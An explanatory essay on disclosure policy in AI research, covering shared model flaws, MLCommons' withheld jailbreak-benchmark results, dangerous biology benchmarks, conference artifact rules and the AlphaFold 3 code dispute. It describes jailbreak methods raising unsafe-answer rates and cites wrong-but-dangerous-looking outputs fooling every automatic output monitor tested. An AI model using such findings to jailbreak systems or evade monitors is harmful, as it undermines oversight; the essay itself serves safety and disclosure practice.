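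The same weakness often affects many companies at once, because their models are built and trained in similar ways. Anthropic escaped the 2024 problem only because it had never offered one of the features involved. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. That advice is sensible when there is one owner, but if five companies share a flaw and their procedures set different waiting periods, the finder cannot satisfy all of them. The first company to announce a fix may also reveal the flaw before the others have fixed it.

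Someone who finds a software flaw could leave it to a coordinator to decide whom to notify. Carlini's team had to decide which companies to contact, and it erred on the side of inclusion, notifying several that were not exposed. A less experienced team might not have known whom to write to. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who report in good faith, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it affects. The Frontier Model Forum circulates warnings among its member companies, but academics and most developers of open models are not members.

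### What MLCommons publishes and what it keeps back

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, had to decide in 2026 how to publish many weaknesses at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then disguised by known jailbreak methods. Disguising the requests raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11% to about 19%. Publishing the full results would have shown readers which method works best on each model for each kind of harm.

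| Material | Public | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | each model's overall grade; results by type of harm and type of attack, averaged over all models | each model's results by type of harm and type of attack |
| Attacks | the general categories | the particular methods, the finished prompts and the code |
| Grading | the rules, stages and measured error rates | the models that did the grading, their instructions and thresholds |
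| Records | | every prompt, response and human judgement |

Maple and colleagues treated each publication as irreversible and judged material by the worst harm it could realistically do. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the average over all models. They held back each model's results on particular harms because they could not yet attach a proper margin of error to them. They plan to publish most of these results when they can.

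Keeping the material secret makes it less useful to attackers and stops developers from training their models to pass the test. The second reason may be stronger, because MLCommons took all its methods from published papers, practitioners and community submissions. Without MLCommons's help, a determined attacker could find many of these methods but not learn which ones succeed most often.

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, everyone can check the finder's claim once a 90-day embargo ends, but most of MLCommons' restricted material has no release date. That makes sense for models that nobody can patch, but the public must rely on whoever gets access. So far, that has included one member organisation that reviewed the attack code. Since the consortium's contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, a reviewer with no stake in any model would be more credible.

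### When AI finds the flaws

A 90-day disclosure period is based on the assumptions that a maker receives reports at a rate its engineers can handle and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. AI has weakened both assumptions. In February 2026, Anthropic warned that the usual 90-day periods might not hold up against the speed and volume at which language models find flaws. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later, nearly all the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and Anthropic allowed makers up to 45 days beyond the usual 90.

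Bad reports take up time as well. Daniel Stenberg leads the volunteer project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer program. In January 2026, he ended the project's payments for reported flaws. Many of the reports were plausible-sounding nonsense written with AI. Stenberg said under 5% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15% in earlier years.

The risk that a second person would find a flaw during an embargo used to be small. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secret software flaws within a year, while a Harvard group estimated 15 to 20% for a wider set of flaws. If rediscovery is equally likely at any time, the chance during a 90-day embargo is between 1% and 5%. But two people who point the same AI model at the same code will tend to find the same flaws. If the average wait for a second finder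 fell to six months, the chance of rediscovery would be about 39% within 90 days and about 52% within Anthropic's 135-day period.

Maintainers need longer embargoes just as long embargoes are becoming less reliable. A longer embargo works only while the flaw stays secret, so helping maintainers write and test fixes is probably more useful than giving them extra weeks.

### Making it cheaper to wait

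Researchers would find it easier to hold back a result if they lost less by publishing second. Conferences can help by treating papers that appear at about the same time as independent, so that a reviewer cannot reject one for lacking novelty because of the other. Journals have a similar policy called scooping protection, a promise not to count a rival's paper against a submission.

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had a submission deadline of 1 February 2024, so Carlini's team sent its paper to the reviewers in confidence while the embargo was still running. Finlayson's preprint appeared six weeks later, when the submission was already on record. ICML gave the Carlini paper one of its best-paper awards, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*, and the two papers cite each other. The wait seems to have done the team very little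 harm.

Carlini's team would have depended on the rules if Finlayson's preprint had come first, on 14 March 2024, before the team had submitted its work anywhere. The table applies current rules to that case.

| Venue | Present rule | Would it protect the team that waited? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | papers that went online after 1 March count as simultaneous, preprints included | yes, at that year's May deadline |
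| ICML 2026 | work made public less than two months before the January deadline counts as simultaneous | no, the next deadline would be ten months away |
| ICLR 2026 | a two-month window for peer-reviewed papers; no duty to compare with work that exists only as a preprint | yes, until a peer-reviewed version of the rival paper is more than two months old |
| PLOS Biology | authors may submit a similar study within six months of a rival's publication | yes, until mid-September |
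| EMBO journals | protection runs from submission, or from the authors' own preprint | no |

The journals in the table publish biology and would not have taken the paper, but their rules are still useful for comparison. EMBO's protection fits the case worst because it starts with a preprint, and a team withholding its work for safety has none. PLOS Biology's fits best because it starts when the rival publishes and requires no earlier step from the team.

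The conference rules were written so that authors would not have to track every new preprint, and they protect people who wait for safety reasons only by accident. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, is the most generous to them and advises its reviewers to ignore any preprint version of a paper they are judging. NeurIPS does not reject papers because of simultaneous work, but it still expects authors to cite that work and compare results where they can. It also checks submissions that closely resemble such work more carefully for plagiarism, so an honest team that waited could face extra questions. Conferences could fix the problem by counting the two-month period for simultaneous work from the end of a documented embargo, with the company that received the report confirming the dates.

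Researchers can also prove priority themselves. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and he revealed the solution two years later. The modern version is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a document. Nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint or write a different text with the same one. A researcher publishes the fingerprint with a date, keeps the document private, and releases it later so that others can check the match. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for flaws it had found with Mythos and could not yet describe, and promised to replace each fingerprint with the full document once the embargo ended.

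A fingerprint is weak protection for a short secret. Anyone could have found the size of GPT-3.5 from a plain fingerprint of the number by computing the fingerprint of every plausible value and looking for a match. Adding a long random string to the text before computing the fingerprint prevents this. A researcher could also cheat by publishing fingerprints of many guesses and later revealing only the correct one, so readers need to know how many fingerprints the researcher has posted.

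A dated fingerprint from November 2023 would have shown which team came first, but it would not have told Finlayson's team that another team was already waiting. Since July 2025, Project Zero has been trying a form of public notice. About a week after it reports a flaw, it announces the maker, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. A similar notice in December 2023 might have prompted Finlayson's team to contact OpenAI before posting. It might equally have prompted other people to look for the flaw, since a language model's interface has only a few features to examine.

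None of these measures would have kept OpenAI's number private. Carlini's team had already agreed to leave it out, and Finlayson's team did not stand to gain credit by including it. OpenAI would have had to persuade Finlayson's team that the number mattered, which would have been hard without explaining what a competitor could learn from it.

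## Conference rules on releasing data and code

Carlini's team had to keep its result quiet for only a few months and could then publish the method. Some data stay dangerous for years. Authors may want to withhold such data, but many conferences now expect them to give readers the data and code behind a paper, and some make this a condition of publication.

Conferences have good reasons to ask for data and code. A reader who can rerun an experiment can find its mistakes, and a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models) is of little use to people who cannot obtain it. They also distrust promises to send data on request, because authors change jobs, lose files or stop answering.

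### What each conference requires

The Evaluations and Datasets track at NeurIPS, which publishes work on how to test AI systems, has the strictest rules on data. Authors must give every reviewer access to the data at submission, without requiring a personal request to the lead researcher, or NeurIPS may reject the paper without review. If the paper is accepted, they must make the data public by the camera-ready deadline, when the final version is due, or NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings. They must also supply a file that describes the dataset, including any risk of misuse, but describing a risk does not excuse them from releasing the data.

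In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) makes an exception for gated access, where users must qualify before they can download anything, if it is necessary for the public good, for example to protect medical records. The procedure for admitting users must already exist, be quick, be open to a large section of the public, and be certain to last for many years. NeurIPS gives the example of PhysioNet, a medical data site that admits anyone who has learned how to handle patient data and agrees to the rules. NeurIPS may reject a paper without review if its authors use a gate for other purposes.

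Authors may also keep a private hold-out set of questions, which they never publish so that nobody can train a model on them, but the main contribution must be the public part. Executable environments, meaning software in which a model carries out tasks, are exempt from the rules on hosting datasets, but authors must still share the code at submission and make it public by the camera-ready deadline. NeurIPS reserves the right to drop a paper if its data change after submission in a way that invalidates the reviews, so a team that spots a danger during review and deletes the most dangerous questions risks having its paper dropped.

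Security researchers routinely handle dangerous material, and their conferences make more allowance for it. USENIX, an association of computing professionals, runs one of the main security conferences. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) requires authors to list every artifact a reader would need to evaluate the paper, and to make each one available at submission. They may withhold an artifact if they explain why in the paper. Acceptable reasons include a licence that forbids sharing, harm to study participants, and attack methods that nobody has yet deployed a defence against.

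Reviewers judge the explanation, and if it doesn't convince them, the authors must release the artifact or USENIX drops the paper. USENIX recommends putting sensitive artifacts in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, with access on request. It rescinds its acceptance if authors restrict material that isn't sensitive. A committee then checks that the promised artifacts are available. According to its *Submission instructions*, USENIX also drops a paper if the authors miss the deadline for this check, which in spring 2026 fell one week after the decisions.

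USENIX's pages are inconsistent about exceptions to its rule on sharing artifacts. Its *Ethics and open science policy*, a short summary, says that authors who do not share their artifacts publicly face immediate rejection, and mentions no exceptions. An author who read only that page could conclude that the conference would never accept a paper based on a dangerous dataset.

Before submitting a paper, authors are also expected by USENIX to report a security flaw to those who can fix it. USENIX may reject the paper if they have not done so and cannot justify the delay. Authors can request an embargo on the paper, but only until the symposium opens, which in 2026 was 12 August.

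The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) has a similar policy, which requires a written justification for anything authors cannot share. Accepted reasons include an unfinished disclosure, the safety or privacy of study subjects, and the risk of releasing attack methods too early. CCS encourages these authors to supply partial, redacted or synthetic versions instead. It follows USENIX's policy for detailed guidance on ethics, so two competing conferences already share a standard on part of the problem.

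The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy strongly encourages authors to submit their artifacts for evaluation after acceptance, but does not require it. It can arrange a delayed release, for instance for an exploit under embargo. It does not evaluate proprietary artifacts that their owners never intend to release, so such work does not receive the badges that certify an artifact.

The general AI conferences also ask for less in their main tracks. NeurIPS encourages main-track authors to share code and data, and asks those who cannot follow its advice on datasets to justify this. It tells reviewers that a "no" on the authors' checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper. In its code of ethics, it asks authors to release high-risk models with safeguards that control their use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. NeurIPS therefore recommends controlled release of dangerous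 models in its general rules but treats controlled release of datasets as exceptional in one of its tracks.

ICML also encourages authors to submit code, and considers how easily available the code is when it decides on papers. Under a new policy, ICML publishes the original submission of every accepted paper, along with its supplementary material, where authors upload code and data. Careful authors who upload dangerous data only for the reviewers could therefore later find it online.

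| Conference (2026) | What authors must make available | When they may hold something back |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, Evaluations and Datasets track | new data, and code if the main contribution is software: to reviewers at submission, to everyone by the final version | a gate that serves the public good and is open to many people, fast and lasting; a private hold-out set beside a public main set |
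| NeurIPS, main track | nothing, but NeurIPS encourages code and data | whenever they can justify it |
| ICML, main track | nothing, but availability of code counts in the decision | at their discretion |
| USENIX Security | every artifact needed to evaluate the paper, at submission | if reviewers accept the written reason; the rest must be open |
| ACM CCS | every artifact needed to evaluate the paper, to the committee during review | with a written reason, such as safety or an unfinished disclosure; CCS encourages redacted versions |
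| IEEE S&P | nothing, but S&P strongly encourages it | at their discretion; embargoed exploits can follow later |

### A biology benchmark that few people may see

Suppose a team has written 500 questions that test whether an AI model can help with dangerous laboratory work on viruses. Much of the danger is in the answer key, which collects practical advice that experts have checked. The team wants to publish its paper, its scoring code, each model's overall score and a few harmless sample questions. It will share the full set only with evaluators whose identity and purpose it has verified, such as AI companies and government testing institutes.

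At the Evaluations and Datasets track, the team's problems begin during review, because the reviewers need access to the questions but are anonymous, so the team cannot vet them. The team could give them a private link or a shared login, and NeurIPS binds its reviewers to confidentiality, but the team would no longer know who had seen the questions.

If NeurIPS accepted the paper, the team would have to publish the set or qualify for gated access. Keeping this knowledge from people who might misuse it is plausibly necessary for the public good. But if only a few dozen institutions get access, the set is not open to a large section of the public, and a small team can hardly guarantee quick answers to applications for many years.

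The track's conditions suit private data better than dangerous data. Even a gate that met them would do little to prevent deliberate misuse. PhysioNet mainly has to stop honest researchers from being careless with patients' records, and training helps with that, but someone who wanted to spread a disease could also take the course and agree to the rules.

The team could instead write several hundred harmless questions, make those its main contribution, and keep the original 500 as a hold-out set, but that would be a different and less informative benchmark. It could also try to present the test as an executable environment, but it would then have to publish the code, which contains the questions.

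NeurIPS's main track would let the team explain why it withheld the data. But the conference directs papers whose main contribution is an evaluation to the other track, and does not let authors switch after submission. To submit to the main track, the team would need a different main contribution, such as a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, with the benchmark in a supporting role. ICML would consider the paper without the questions, provided the team kept them out of the supplementary files, but it might count their absence against the paper.

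The security conferences would suit the team's plan better, as long as the paper was about security. USENIX rejects AI papers with no relevance to systems security, so the team would have to study, for example, how well jailbreaks get models to answer its questions. The team could then archive the full set of questions and approve each request for access, which is almost exactly what it wanted.

The team would first have to convince the USENIX reviewers that it has a good reason to withhold the questions. USENIX gives the example of attack methods that have no defence. That danger should pass once somebody builds a defence, but the danger from knowledge about a virus may never pass. The reviewers are experts in computer security and may not be able to tell a harmless virology question from a dangerous one. If they wrongly rejected the reason, the team would have to release the questions or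 give up the paper. CCS would also want a written reason, and would welcome redacted questions. At IEEE S&P, the team could publish its paper without the badges.

### One conference at a time

Authors cannot submit the same paper to several conferences and see which one accepts their terms. Refereeing takes a lot of unpaid time, so conferences forbid simultaneous submission. USENIX treats it as dishonesty or fraud, and NeurIPS may reject a paper for it at any stage.

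The conference dates would have made it hard for the biology team to resubmit after a rejection. USENIX's second deadline for the 2026 symposium was 5 February, and it announced its decisions on 14 May, eight days after the NeurIPS deadline of 6 May. To switch to NeurIPS in time, the team would have had to withdraw before 16 April, because USENIX does not allow withdrawals once authors can respond to the reviews. ICML's next deadline was in January 2027. A team that tried NeurIPS first would have waited 141 days for its decision on 24 September, then until January to submit to ICML, and probably until about May to hear the result.

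NeurIPS and USENIX both allow authors to post a preprint during review, so the team can share its findings without waiting. The delay affects formal publication, which jobs and grants depend on. Each rejection gives the team a stronger reason to release the questions.

Submitting to one conference after another also helps authors who have bad reasons for withholding data or code. Suppose a company wants to keep a dataset private for commercial reasons and tells reviewers that releasing it would be dangerous. If each committee has a 20% chance of believing this, and the committees judge independently, the chance that at least one of three believes it is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. This is the first section's formula for the unilateralist's curse, with the most credulous committee deciding the outcome. Committees are fairly independent in practice, since NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for a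 paper's earlier reviews because those could reveal who wrote it.

Conferences could reduce both problems by recognising each other's rulings on whether a dataset is too dangerous to publish. USENIX already lets its chairs show confidential submissions to the chairs of other conferences to catch duplicates. A panel that included biologists could use a similar channel to give one ruling that several conferences accepted, before a paper was submitted anywhere. Researchers with a good benchmark would save months, and a company with a weak excuse for withholding data would have only one chance to use it.

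### How authors released real benchmarks

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. It was released in 2024, after sensitive and export-controlled material was removed. Most of the questions cover knowledge that tends to go with the most dangerous knowledge, rather than the dangerous knowledge itself. The paper, which appeared at ICML, also introduced a method for making a model forget such knowledge.

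Anyone can use WMDP, which has made it a common test. The drawback is that it measures danger indirectly. A model may answer questions about neighbouring facts correctly without being able to help make a weapon, and a developer can train a model to fail the public questions without removing its other dangerous knowledge.

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which is similar to the imaginary team's benchmark, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Its makers, led by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published the results in a paper but restricted access to the questions. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. AI companies have since cited scores on the test in the safety reports that accompany their models. Restricting access keeps the answers from people who might misuse them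 and makes it harder for developers to train on them by accident. But most readers of the safety reports cannot check whether the questions measure what the companies say they do.

*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) uses a sanitised release. The benchmark has 480 prompts, built from 24 scenarios, that place requests for dangerous biomedical information in a harmless-looking context. The paper replaces restricted materials, organisms and quantities with placeholders. The records for release may redact sensitive prompts and the models' answers, but they keep the identifiers and the labels for how much each answer gave away, and they show whether the model's provider blocked the request. Users must agree to responsible-use terms before they get the data.

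An outsider can therefore recompute the benchmark's statistics but cannot run the redacted prompts on newer models. The agreement is a weak safeguard on its own because people with bad intentions can also accept its terms, so the redactions provide most of the protection. USENIX and CCS would recognise the use of redactions, since both prefer an incomplete artifact to none.

These three teams each decided what to withhold without advance guidance on what a conference would accept. Their choices differ partly because their material does. Multiple-choice questions about background knowledge can survive filtering, but practical questions whose value lies in a precise answer usually can't.

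### AI agents that attack computers

Code can be as hard to release safely as a set of questions. An AI agent that carries out cyberattacks can help defenders, because companies pay people to attack their systems to find weaknesses. It can also help criminals, and a conference that requires artifacts adds to the pressure to publish the agent.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) proposes that conferences and journals require a structured dual-use assessment next to the methods section. Authors would state how much the work helps defenders compared with attackers, what safeguards they added, whether they could undo the release of the artifacts, and how easily others could put the work to use. The proposal follows the life sciences, where some institutions and funders review research for potential misuse before it begins. The paper also recommends putting components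 that help attackers behind access controls.

With such a form, almost every author would probably acknowledge that their work could be misused, but more of them would add safeguards only if reviewers could reject a paper for a poor answer. USENIX has moved in this direction. Its reviewers evaluate the ethics of every submission, and its chairs may reject a paper without review for an inadequate ethics statement. Authors would still fill in the form after finishing the research, when they have the least reason to decide against publishing it.

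### Two proposals for graded disclosure

Current rules mostly distinguish between data that researchers release publicly and data that they must justify withholding. Two papers from 2026 propose intermediate steps, each with conditions.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for papers that claim an advanced model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or ready for release. A benchmark score alone would not count as such a claim. But the rules would cover any paper that reported a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, whatever the result, so they would probably cover the biology team's paper. Authors would list each safety claim and place it in one of three tiers.

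| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | release adds no material risk | the prompts, code, scoring rules and exact model version, enough to rerun the test | the full claim |
| Controlled | release is risky, but confidential review is feasible | everything to a confidential panel or approved auditor; a summary and the reasons for redaction to the public | a strong but qualified claim |
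| Restricted | even confidential review is not feasible | the claim, and an explanation of why neither other tier is possible | background information, but no claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

The best part of the scheme is that authors who show less evidence must also claim less. A company that used danger as a pretext for secrecy would therefore have to weaken its conclusions. Under USENIX's rules, authors with a good reason for withholding data can leave their conclusions unchanged.

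The panel would have five to seven members, all unaffiliated academics or staff of national AI safety institutes. They would serve three-year terms and step aside from any case where they had worked with the authors in the past five years. A log would record who had opened the files. National institutes, independent evaluators and trusted university laboratories would host the material, because NeurIPS lacks the secure systems and legal agreements to do so. The Center for AI Safety, a named candidate for hosting, helped build WMDP, so the rules on conflicts of interest would have to cover hosts as well as panel members.

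Vishwarupe and colleagues propose introducing all this over three years. In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist, which would need no new panel. In the second, it would try confidential review on at most five papers. In the third, it would add visible labels and penalties. Five papers a year is a sensible pilot, but the Virology Capabilities Test, BioDisclose and the MLCommons benchmark described earlier would already fill three of those places.

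*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sorts the artifacts themselves into four ordered levels. The last column of the table applies these levels to the imaginary biology benchmark.

| Level | What the authors release | In the biology example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | code, data, the evaluation procedure and overall results | the scoring code and each model's overall score |
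| L1, public with redactions | the artifacts without the dangerous parts, and a logged reason | questions without organisms, quantities or answers |
| L2, controlled access | sensitive artifacts, to vetted outsiders who agree to terms | all 500 questions and answers, for approved evaluators |
| L3, delayed release | the existence of the artifact and the reason for withholding it now, the rest later | the full set, if the knowledge stops being dangerous |

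Navaie also proposes that a committee consider each restriction, whereas conference rules mostly leave the decision to ordinary reviewers. The committee would have at least three members, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the subject. It would have to record who could misuse the artifact and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when to review the decision. A public log would list the members and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge a decision, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge would have to be new members.

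The committee would give the biology team the expert judgement that USENIX's reviewers may lack. The review date would also address a weakness of MLCommons's policy, under which most restricted material has no release date. But the lead researcher has an interest in the outcome and should perhaps give evidence to the committee but not sit on it.

Neither scheme would bind a conference that did not adopt it. Even if a committee put the biology questions at L2 and fully documented its decision, the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track could still remove the paper for not making them public. To fix this, NeurIPS would have to accept approval by a committee or panel in place of public release.

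### Safety claims that nobody can check

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that withholding evidence weakens a safety claim, and that the field sets lower standards of evidence for claims that matter more. Anyone can rerun a test of how well a model recognises pictures, but a company's claim that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons often rests on a few paragraphs of prose, even though governments may rely on it.

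Some errors in safety tests can be found only by someone who has the underlying material. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work showing that reported differences in jailbreak success rates often come from measurement choices. In another experiment they cite, models answered harmful requests with text that looked dangerous but was wrong, and this fooled every automatic output monitor the researchers tried. If that happened in a private biology test, the published score would overstate the danger, and readers could not tell without seeing the models' answers.

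Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that evidence can face scrutiny without being public, as when hospital ethics boards read patients' files or security teams examine exploits before anyone announces them. They are answering the objection that the most important tests are also the most dangerous to publish, so a rule demanding reproducibility would either spread hazards or keep the best evidence out of print. If nobody independent may see the evidence even in confidence, they say, researchers should claim less. Their answer is persuasive for most cases, including the biology benchmark, whose creators were willing all along to share it with vetted evaluators.

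Keeping a test private can also make its results better evidence, because the questions stay out of developers' training data. According to a company transparency index cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, no major developer in 2025 adequately disclosed how far its training and test data overlapped. A score on a private test that a trusted outsider has examined may therefore be better evidence than a score on a public one. NeurIPS's current rules recognise this advantage only for a hold-out set, not for the main dataset.

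Access also achieves little unless somebody uses it. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI safety and alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person did the coding, and with so few papers, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Even so, the result suggests that getting data released is not enough to get claims checked. A panel required to examine the material and report on it might produce more checking than a public download that nobody opens.

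A conference standard would also miss many of the most important claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview as their example because Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report and relied largely on its own methods. But Anthropic published those claims itself, without needing a conference's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a standing that a corporate report lacks. That may be true of new methods, but a company launching a model will not wait 141 days for referees. The British institute tested Mythos with access to the model and published its results within days, and those tests were already close to what the controlled tier would provide.

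The rules would mostly affect academics and independent evaluators, who need conference papers more than companies do. Vishwarupe and colleagues would invite ICML and ICLR to adopt the scheme in its third year, so until then authors who disliked the NeurIPS panel could wait for another conference's deadline. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, because whoever adopts stricter standards first takes on a burden that others avoid. NeurIPS has overcome this problem before. Its 2019 reproducibility checklist later spread to ICML, ICLR and the main conference on language processing, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. But a checklist takes an author an hour or so, whereas a confidential panel needs secure computers, legal agreements and scarce experts, which several conferences could more easily provide together.

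## AlphaFold 3 in Nature: a paper published without its code

Conferences, and often journals, can drop a paper if its authors have no good reason for withholding the code. In May 2024, Nature chose not to use this power when it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code that other scientists needed to run the model. The paper, by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, describes how AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of biological molecules.

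### What the model does and why others wanted the code

A protein is a long chain that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released with open code in 2021, predicts that shape from the chain's sequence. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, a category that includes most drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 428 known structures of a protein bound to a small molecule. AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within two ångströms of its true position, roughly the width of an atom, in about 76% of cases. Standard programs did much worse, even though they had information about the protein's solved structure. The paper also lists faults, such as predicting the mirror image of part of a molecule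 in 4.4% of cases.

Other scientists wanted to check these results and build on the model. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, was one of the paper's reviewers. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, he wrote in his review that AlphaFold 2's open code had let people run predictions in bulk and adapt the model to particular types of protein. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University had rebuilt AlphaFold 2 to study how well it predicts shapes absent from its training data.

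DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 as a free website for non-commercial use. Users could run 10 jobs a day at first, later 20, and had to choose small molecules from a fixed list. Outsiders therefore could not test it on a new drug candidate, although one of the paper's main claims was that it could predict how drugs bind.

### Nature's rule and the exception

The Nature journals' code rule was about ten years old by then. *Ctrl alt share* (2015) reports that *Nature* and its sister journals had begun requiring authors to declare where their custom code was and how accessible it was. By 2024, authors also had to make code promptly available to readers "without undue qualifications" as a condition of publication. The publisher's *Our Code Policy* entitles reviewers to ask for code and lists the Nature journals among those that require it for peer review. Its example of an acceptable exception is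 code that would expose study participants' private data if shared. Editors judged any other reason for withholding code and could decline a paper if important code was unavailable.

In February 2024, Springer Nature extended its code-sharing policy to its other journals. UKSG (2024) reported that nothing changed for journals that already had a policy. The rule was clear about what authors had to share, but it left editors to decide what justified an exception.

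Dunbrack asked for the code repeatedly during his review, did not get it, and told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. They did not show him the revised version before publication. The paper included pseudocode instead, a detailed description of the algorithms that programmers can follow but not run.

### Three explanations

Google DeepMind said that offering the model through a website supported research while protecting its commercial interests, according to Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available*. Those interests included Isomorphic Labs, which was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs and had partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis, as Fortune (2024) reported on the day the paper was published.

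Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, gave a different kind of reason. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), she said that editors weigh many factors when they decide on code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity", and that in such cases the journal works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. She was describing Nature's general practice and did not say that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous, but many readers took her statement as an explanation of this case.

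Google DeepMind had reached the opposite conclusion about the danger on the day the paper came out. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) wrote that the company had consulted more than 50 experts. They applied a marginal-risk test, arguing that the model was safe to release because it did not materially raise the risk compared with other available tools. The company blocked a small number of viral proteins on the website, but called this an experiment that might inform the screening of more powerful models.

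The assessment does not quite settle whether releasing the code would have been safe, because it accompanied a release through a website where Google could block requests. But if Google had thought the code dangerous, it could have said so. Its commercial explanation for withholding the code fits the facts better than a safety concern does.

Nature gave a third reason in an editorial later that month. Private companies fund most of the world's research but do not publish much of it in journals, and Nature wanted them to submit their work for peer review. This aim is reasonable, but it justifies an exception for companies whether or not their code is dangerous.

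### The open letter

In their letter to the editors, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues made three main objections. The missing code had compromised peer review. The website's limits kept scientists from verifying the paper's claims or using the model on a large scale. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and nobody could then fully check the copy against the original.

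The signatories wanted journals to enforce their written policies on code during review and at publication, whoever the authors were. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but said the paper disclosed only as much as they would expect from an announcement on a company website. In an opinion article in Undark, one signatory said DeepMind should have posted the paper only as a preprint until it was ready to release everything needed to reproduce the results.

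The letter had ten authors. More than 650 scientists had endorsed it by 16 May, eight days after the paper appeared, and more than 1,000 by the end of the month. After the first 500 signatures, senior staff at DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced on X that they were working to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They may already have planned the release, but *Scientific slop* (2026) attributes it to community pressure.

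### The release and the rebuilds

Google DeepMind kept its promise a few days early. On 11 November 2024, 187 days after publication, it posted the code for running AlphaFold 3 and began accepting requests for the weights. Nature added a link to the code in an addendum on 27 November.

The terms were much narrower than AlphaFold 2's. Anyone may download the code for non-commercial purposes, but it is of little use without the weights, which Google shares at its sole discretion, according to its *AlphaFold 3* request form. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), only non-commercial organisations such as universities, charities and government bodies may use the weights or the predictions made with them. The terms also forbid using the predictions to train a similar model. DeepMind did not release the code for training AlphaFold 3.

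By then, other groups had started to rebuild the model from the paper.

| Model | Made by | Public from | Time after the paper | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | under 4 months | non-commercial researchers |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, an American start-up | September 2024 | 4 months | anyone through a website; downloads were non-commercial at first, later open to all |
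| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | by early November 2024 | 6 months or less | non-commercial users at first, later anyone |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind | November 2024 | 6 months | non-commercial organisations, with weights on request |
| Boltz-1 | researchers at MIT | November 2024 | 6 months | anyone, including the training code |
| OpenFold3 | an academic and industry consortium that includes AlQuraishi's group | October 2025 | over 17 months | anyone |

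Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 placed 77% of small molecules correctly, effectively tying AlphaFold 3's score of about 76% on the same benchmark. The MIT team also reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) compares three of the rebuilds on six measures of accuracy. Protenix leads on four and Boltz-1 on two, but Protenix's own developers made the comparison.

Outsiders could test AlphaFold 3 properly once they had the weights. *PoseX* (2025) compared locally run copies of AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 with conventional programs for fitting drugs to proteins, and found that AI methods did better. This supports the Nature paper's claim about drugs, which reviewers could not check by running the code.

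*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) rates AlphaFold 3 as still better than the Boltz rebuilds at predicting protein structure. But Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also estimates how strongly a drug binds to its target, which AlphaFold 3 does not.

### What the delay protected

Academic scientists waited six months for the code, and companies are still waiting because the terms remain non-commercial. Researchers who sped up both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 wrote in *Blitz* (2026) that they would openly release their version of Boltz-2 but could not share the AlphaFold 3 weights or anything derived from them.

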